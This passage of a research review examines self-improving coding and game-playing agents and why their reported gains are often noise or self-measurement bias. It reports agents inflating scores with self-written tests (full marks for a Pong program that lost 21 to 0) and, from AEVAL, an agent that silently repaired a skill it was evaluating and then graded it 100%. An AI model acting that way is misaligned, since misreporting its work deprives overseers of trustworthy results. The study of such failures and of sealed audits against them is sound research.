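| Harness evolution | A model rewrites one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Task-specific harness edits | A model rewrites the harness for each task separately | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

The 82.0% for repeated sampling is the score for the best of five attempts, chosen using the tests, so it isn't really a first-attempt score. The fair comparison is with the 79.0% that harness evolution reached in five attempts. Five different harnesses did slightly worse than the same harness used five times, and almost all of the difference came from GPT-5.4 mini.

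The evolved harness's gain, from 67.6% to 69.7%, is small compared with the noise. With GPT-5.4 mini, the unchanged starting harness scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in another.

Agents in ordinary use seldom have hidden tests for selecting an answer, so the scores without those tests better reflect ordinary use. Without them, the model picked one of its own five answers and reached 72.3%, while the evolved harness scored slightly below the starting one.

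But the budgets match only for this set of tasks. Repeated sampling needs five attempts for every new task, while a better harness needs one search and then one attempt per task. Over thousands of tasks, a harness that gained even 3 points could be the better choice, provided the gain carries over to tasks the search never used.

### What 34 test tasks can miss

To check this, Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 training tasks, 10 validation tasks for choosing among the evolved harnesses, and 34 test tasks. On the test tasks, the average score was 63.2% with both the starting harness and the evolved one. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With 34 tasks and two runs, the gain is about one extra success and the loss is about one extra failure. Doubling the search budget for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help.

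The unchanged agent's results imply a standard error of about 4.2 points for one run on 34 tasks. The difference between two harnesses, each run twice, also has a standard error of about 4.2 points, which falls to 2.4 when averaged over three models. A single model would therefore need to gain more than 8 points to stand out from the noise, and the three-model average would need to gain 4.7.

The choice of tasks adds more luck. If a new harness fixes one task in 20, there is a 17% chance that none of those tasks is among the 34. The next table combines both kinds of luck. It assumes that the harness fixes the same tasks for all three models and spoils none:

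| True gain on tasks of this kind | Chance that the average gain is zero or negative | Chance that it exceeds 4.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 22% | 30% |
| 5 points | 12% | 49% |
| 10 points | 3% | 82% |
| 15 points | below 1% | 95% |

If the harness instead fixes 10% of tasks and breaks 5%, for the same net gain of 5 points, the chance of a flat or negative result rises to about 24%. So the study makes a gain of 10 points unlikely but provides little evidence for or against a gain of 3 to 5 points.

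The test also put harness evolution at a disadvantage because the search had only ten validation tasks for choosing among five harnesses. An unchanged agent's score on ten tasks varies by about 8 points from run to run, so the best harness could easily have scored below a worse one.

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat result to severe overfitting to the training tasks. Their results support this only weakly, because harness evolution had gained just 2.1 points on those tasks. A simpler explanation seems to be that the edits had little effect on either set of tasks. Many were sensible general rules that a strong model may follow anyway, such as producing a first version early and rechecking the task's constraints before finishing.

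Newer studies of harness search have adopted parts of this protocol. *HarnessFlow* (2026) selects on validation tasks and reports results on separate test tasks. *MESH-Harness* (2026) does the same and gives each competing search method 40 candidate evaluations. Giving each method the same number of evaluations shows which one is best, but showing whether searching was worth the compute requires a baseline such as repeated sampling.

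### Adapting to a single game

Rewriting the harness did help on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal. For each level an agent completes, its score is the number of actions a human needs divided by the number the agent needs, squared and then capped at 1.15, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a human gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more.

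Wang and colleagues let two models play the 25 public games with up to 2,000 actions per game. The agent could change its harness during play, and the conditions differed in how much of it was open to change:

| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its written notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Notes, skills, tools and automatic triggers | 77.5 | 38.2 |

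When the whole harness could be changed, the score rose in 19 of the 25 games for Claude and in 18 for GPT. The average gains were 34 and 17 points, with standard errors of about 7 and 5 based on the variation between games, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

In one game, tools helped GPT-5.6 Terra match small symbols that it misread by eye. When it could only write notes, it tried one combination after another for more than 1,300 actions on the second level and never solved it. With the ability to write tools, it made a short program that read the pixels exactly and recognised rotated or mirrored symbols, and then solved the level in 32 actions.

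In these games, both methods had the same action budget but could use different amounts of computation, because the scoring rules did not count thinking or running tools. In a second experiment, on five games from the EdgeBench benchmark, both methods had 12 hours, including time spent editing the harness. The average best score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. This evidence is weaker because it covers only five games, and GPT-5.4's scores fell slightly on two of them.

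The game results don't contradict the flat result on Terminal-Bench, because the two experiments test different claims. In the games, the agent built tools for one game and was scored on that same game. This is a fair test of whether it can adapt, because the aim was only to win that game. A tool that reads one game's symbols may be useless in every other game without lowering the score.

The shop's agent might likewise write a script to sort through one customer's 300 orders. If the script settles that complaint, it was worth writing, but adding it to the harness for all future emails requires evidence from other customers. The task-specific edits on Terminal-Bench were often of this kind. One told the agent to copy a damaged database's files before opening it, and the agent then passed that task in every later round. One could test whether the game-playing agents had learned anything general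 by giving them the tools from half of the games and testing them on the other half.

### Coding agents that edit their own code

Some coding agents go further and rewrite the program they run on. The best known is described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It archives every version that runs and can still edit code, and any archived version may become the parent of the next. Versions with high scores and few offspring are most likely to be chosen. Because old versions stay available, a version that scored well by luck can waste effort but can't ruin the whole search. Sun and colleagues imitated this archive in their forest experiment.

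Luck matters more when the search ends and someone picks the highest scorer. After 80 rounds, the best version had raised the success rate from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection. Those tasks came from Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 programming exercises in several languages. On all 225, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. If the starting and best versions did as well on the 50 tasks as before, the gain on the other 175 was about 14 points, so the optimism gap was about 10 points.

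A 14-point gain on unseen tasks is still substantial, and a further check suggests that most of the improvement was not specific to one benchmark. A version evolved on SWE-bench, the software repair benchmark, without using Polyglot in the search, scored 28.9% on Polyglot. The version selected on Polyglot scored only slightly higher.

Part of the improvement may come from more attempts, though. One of the changes the agent made to its own workflow was to try a task several times and have a model pick the best solution. Zhang and colleagues compared the result with simpler searches and with human-built agents, but not with the starting agent given the same number of tries.

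Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a version's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. When choosing a parent, their search therefore pools the test results of each version and all its descendants. For each version, it draws a random success rate from the range that fits the pooled results, then extends the version with the highest draw. Pooling also reduces noise, because each decision rests on more tests.

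The final choice also accounts for some versions having been tested on only a few tasks. The search ranks versions by a chosen percentile of the plausible range for their success rate. At the 1st percentile, a version that solved 9 of 10 tasks scores about 53%, and one that solved 80 of 100 scores about 69%. This protects against choosing a version that got lucky on a few tasks, but it doesn't correct for the number of versions tried.

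Two other teams have retested this search. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, compared it with their own system, which shows the agent two runs at once when it proposes an edit, such as its failures on two different tasks. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, ran twelve searches per setting and kept the test tasks separate throughout. The table shows gains over the starting agent, in percentage points:

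| System and source of the test | Gain on tasks used in the search | Gain on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin, own test | 24.0 (Polyglot) | About 14 (rest of Polyglot), 4.5 (SWE-bench) |
| Darwin, own test | 30.0 (SWE-bench) | 14.7 (Polyglot) |
| Huxley, own test | 8.2 (SWE-bench Verified) | 5.3 (SWE-bench Lite) |
| Huxley, Liu and colleagues | 27.1 (Polyglot) | −3.4 (SWE-bench Pro), 1.6 (SWE-bench Multilingual) |
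| Mendel, Liu and colleagues | 42.4 (Polyglot) | 10.0 (SWE-bench Pro), 13.3 (SWE-bench Multilingual) |
| Huxley, Darzi and colleagues | Not reported | 3.7 and 6.6 (rest of Polyglot), 3.9 and 4.2 (rest of HumanEval+) |

The apparent clear advantage of Liu and colleagues' own system is uncertain, because their scores suggest that each test had only 60 tasks. If so, a difference of 13.3 points has a standard error of up to 9 points. Huxley's changes of −3.4 and 1.6 points would correspond to solving about two fewer tasks and one more, respectively.

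The retest by Darzi and colleagues is the most reliable because it includes twelve searches per setting. All four gains were more than twice their standard errors, so this kind of search produces real but modest improvements on new tasks from the same benchmark. Taking the best of 96 early edits, judged on 16 tasks, achieved about half of the gain with roughly 70% of the evaluations.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², an agent that improves other programs and rewrites its own code. Every version gets the same amount of money for each task, so it can't score higher by buying more attempts. It sees only public scores while it works, and the system uses a separate hidden score to decide which versions to promote. In one eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and promoted seven.

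The promoted versions did better than the original on four benchmarks not used in the search. The version from step 85 had a higher hidden score than the one from step 47, but each did better than the other on two of the four benchmarks. The last two promotions may have been partly luck, since the rule promotes any version whose score beats the best so far. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single false promotion can derail the rest of the search, because every later rewrite builds on it.

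One of the agent's own changes was meant to guard against lucky scores. It lowered each candidate's score according to how far it was from the median of the best few scores. But the penalty left the candidates in the same order, so it never changed which one the agent picked.

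## Game-playing programs judged by tests the agent wrote

The people who built Terminal-Bench wrote its hidden tests, so an unhelpful edit could raise an agent's score only by luck, and more runs reduce the effect of luck. When an agent writes both the program and the tests, both can contain the same mistake, and rerunning the tests won't reveal it.

### Heuristic Learning

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) uses the term Heuristic Learning for a loop in which a coding agent improves a rule-based program instead of training a neural network. The agent runs the program, studies logs and replays, edits the code and its tests, and tries again. Weng used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4.

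In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. An early version of the agent's program scored 387 points and then stopped scoring, because the ball kept repeating a path that hit no more bricks. The agent found this in a replay and made the program shift its aim whenever it had gone a long time without scoring, which raised the score to 507. Later edits raised it to 839 and then to 864, the highest possible score.

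Weng also ran the agent unattended on 57 Atari games, six times per game. On a scale where 1 is human performance, the median score across games was 0.83 using the better of two input types for each game, and 1.18 using the best single run for each game. Two standard neural-network methods scored 0.80 and 0.98. Some of the increase from 0.83 to 1.18 probably comes from picking lucky runs, although the runs produced different programs and some must have been better than others.

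These scores came from the games, so the agent could not have raised them by writing easier tests. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used an outside referee in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* Their agents wrote programs for 12 games from a university programming competition, and these programs played against 1,920 written by people. Claude Opus 5.5 finished first in six of the games. In another game, GLM-5.3 climbed from 41st place to second, although two of its edits dropped it to 46th and 43rd before it restored its best version.

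### Full marks for a program that lost 21 to 0

In July 2026, another group of researchers tested what happens when the agent also writes the tests that score its work. Seven models started with weak programs for five Atari games and edited both the programs and the tests for ten rounds. The researchers then measured each program's true performance in 30 hidden games, which changed the rules slightly in ways the agent could not observe. For example, the hidden games sometimes repeated the player's previous action.

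GPT-5.5 gave full marks to its Pong program, which lost 21 to 0. GPT-5.5's Breakout programs averaged 7.4 points, compared with a human reference score of 30.5. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the model's final score for its own program was at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the programs did worse than random play. The changed rules explain part of the gap, but a useful program should still beat random play.

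Some agents never found a good program, while others found one and then lost it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its self-score stayed close to 1 throughout.

Agents' own tests also predict correctness poorly in ordinary software work. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten coding agents on 73 software features, each divided into several stages. The agent's last test of its own passed in 73.8% of the stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that passed them. Where the agent's last test failed, 45.2% of stages still passed the hidden tests. Some of the agents' tests covered the right behaviour but expected the wrong result.

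### Why more data doesn't help

A measure can be noisy, biased or both. Averaging over n tasks reduces only the noise:

average squared error = bias² + variance / n

For example, if the shop counts customers who give up as resolved emails, an instruction that lowers the true success rate by 5 points might show a measured gain of 5 points on average. The table shows the chance that the shop promotes this instruction:

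| Test emails | Fair measure, keep if better | Biased measure, keep if better | Biased measure, Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32% | 68% | 1% |
| 400 | 7% | 93% | 9% |
| 4,000 | below 0.1% | over 99.9% | 96% |

More emails make the mistake rarer when the measure is fair, but almost certain when it is biased. The Bonferroni correction requires stronger evidence, but a large enough biased test will produce it. Deflation, PACE and REUSE have the same weakness because they all assume that a useless candidate has no built-in advantage on the test. This is why the planted trading strategy that used future prices passed every test.

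A large sample can mislead badly if it is biased, as surveys of Covid vaccination in the United States show. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 the survey overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points, making it about as accurate as a random sample of ten people. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by about 4 points.

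Repeating an unreliable check has the same limitation. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows that taking the majority result of many runs makes a randomised check more reliable but doesn't change which answers it accepts.

There is also a general limit on what an agent can learn from the evidence it sees. Imagine two situations, one in which the new program is better than the incumbent and one in which it is worse. Let D be the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any visible outcome. (Statisticians call this the total variation distance.) A promotion rule that uses only visible evidence can be at most D more likely to promote the better program than the worse one. Its error rates in the two situations therefore add up to at least 1 − D, so

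larger error rate ≥ (1 − D) / 2

If the agent's tests never cover the conditions that matter, D is zero, and no rule can guarantee an error rate below 50%, however many tests the agent runs. If each independent test is even slightly informative, D grows toward 1 as the agent runs more of them, so more data helps when a measure is merely noisy.

*FeatureArc* gives a rough idea of D in practice. About 77% of the correct stages ended with a passing self-test, but so did about 70% of the faulty ones, so D was about 0.07. Any rule based on the final self-test alone would therefore misclassify at least 47% of the correct stages or at least 47% of the faulty ones.

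### Stricter tests and a sealed audit

The Atari experiment included two restrictions on self-written tests. One stopped the agent from visibly weakening its tests, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial baseline. Under each restriction, four of six models ended with worse Breakout programs than without it. An agent can satisfy both restrictions by adding tests for unrepresentative situations and beating a very weak baseline.

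A sealed audit, run by software outside the agent's control, worked better. It compared each candidate with the incumbent and kept the incumbent if the candidate was clearly worse. The agent could not see the audit and learned only whether the candidate passed. GPT-5.5's average Breakout score rose from 7.4 to 15.2, about half the human reference score, and the other five models improved too.

Much of this benefit may come from being able to keep the incumbent at all. In a smaller comparison, the researchers gave every method the same number of candidates and included a gate that relied on the agent's own evidence. The table shows true Breakout scores:

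| Model | No gate | Gate using the agent's own evidence | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

The agent's own gate achieved about 80% of the audit's average gain. This suggests that self-written tests can greatly overrate a program and still help an agent notice when a new version is worse. The audit's 1.5-point advantage is small for an experiment of this size. The audit did better than the agent's own gate for all six models in the main experiment, but the methods in that experiment didn't all have the same number of candidates.

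The main results are averages over three random seeds, and some vary widely between seeds. On three other games, the final program was better with the audit in 9 of 12 comparisons, tied in 2 and worse in 1. Gemini 3 Flash's average score on Ms. Pac-Man rose from 1,572 to 1,713, but its unaudited runs were spread over about 3,300 points, so the gain is very weak evidence that the audit helped. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average on the same game rose from 204 to 1,092, which is much more than the spread of its runs.

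### Tests that match the program and tests that are simply wrong

Tests that an agent writes itself can make a program look better than it is in two ways. One is selection, where the agent keeps changing the program and the tests until they agree. The other is mismeasurement, where the agent misunderstands the task, so any test it writes will be wrong, even for a program it has never seen.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing a program affects the tests a model writes for it. They collected faulty programs written by language models and asked five models to write tests for them. Tests based only on the task description detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the model had seen the faulty code detected about 14%. The number of tests and the share of code they covered did not explain the difference.

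Seeing the code therefore lowered the detection rate by about 11 points, but even the independent tests missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had chosen faults that were hard to find, so independent tests would probably catch more in ordinary use. An earlier paper, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also found that faulty code leads to worse tests. On simple programming problems, 80.4% of the models' tests were correct when the models saw correct code, compared with 57.1% when they saw faulty code. But the models were less easily misled by code they had written themselves.

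*AEVAL* (2026) describes a more extreme case from a deployed product. An agent that was supposed to evaluate a skill found it broken, repaired it without reporting the change, and ran it again. The agent then gave the skill a 100% pass grade based on checks it wrote after seeing the corrected output.

An agent's tests can also mismeasure a program without having been matched to it. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a small model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote its own tasks, ran its own code to get the answers, and trained on solutions that matched those answers. Because the code contained the misreading, so did the answers on every task the researchers checked. After three more rounds of training, the model answered correctly at most 3% of the time on problems where the misreading mattered.

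When a version of the model without the misreading wrote the code for the answers, that figure rose to between 23% and 58%. This is probably close to the best a second opinion can do, because the researchers knew that the other version did not share the error. The correction also introduced a new mistake, in which the model counted too many items in 18% to 38% of its answers when the limit n did not appear in a list. A test that covered only the original misreading would have missed this.

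Exchanging tests between runs would help separate the two causes in the Atari experiment. Researchers could score each final program on its own tests, on tests from other runs of the same model that never saw that program, and on a fair hidden test, all on the same scale:

own score − hidden score = (own score − exchanged score) + (exchanged score − hidden score)

If a program scored 95% on its own tests, 80% on exchanged tests and 60% on the hidden test, matching would account for 15 points and shared mismeasurement for 20. To divide the 15 points further, the researchers could have the model write new tests after seeing the finished program, then leave both the program and the tests unchanged. If the program scored higher on its original tests than on the new ones, the difference would come from the repeated selection. Tests from a different model would show how much of the mismeasurement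 is specific to one model.

### An audit that becomes an evaluation set

A sealed audit used every round is a reused evaluation set, and luck affects its scores too. In one Breakout run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a candidate program replaced the incumbent because it scored 14.2 on the audit and the incumbent scored 12.7. The candidate's true score was 13.8, and the incumbent's was 17.6. The audit then rejected 19 later candidates, so the worse program stayed in place.

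Hiding the audit's scores from agents slows the damage from reusing its test cases. When the researchers showed agents the scores after a rejection, five of six models ended with worse Breakout programs, and the sixth did no better. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7. Accept-or-reject answers reveal less, but the information still accumulates, so a long run needs either error control like that of Sun and colleagues or new test cases for every audit. An audit of a video game can easily get new cases from fresh random seeds, but the shop has to wait for more emails.

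Yang and colleagues' competition has a similar weakness. An agent could request up to 16 full evaluations against the same human-written programs, and its highest rating counted. If it submitted 16 equally good programs, the highest rating would overstate their strength by about 1.8 standard errors on average. The agent also saw its results against each opponent, so it could adapt to those opponents. First place in such a competition is still impressive, but it doesn't show how well the program would do against new opponents.

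An agent can help improve its own judges if an outside measure determines which judge is kept. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents and code reviewers improve together. A new reviewer replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of code changes labelled as accepted or rejected, with an added reward for rejecting agent-written changes that earlier reviewers had accepted. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers aren't comparable.

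The best coding agent from this search solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search without the evolving reviewer. The percentages suggest that each figure comes from about 112 test runs. If so, the difference is eight runs, which could be chance. The system also uses the same labelled changes each time it replaces the reviewer, so a reviewer can be promoted by luck, just as an instruction can.
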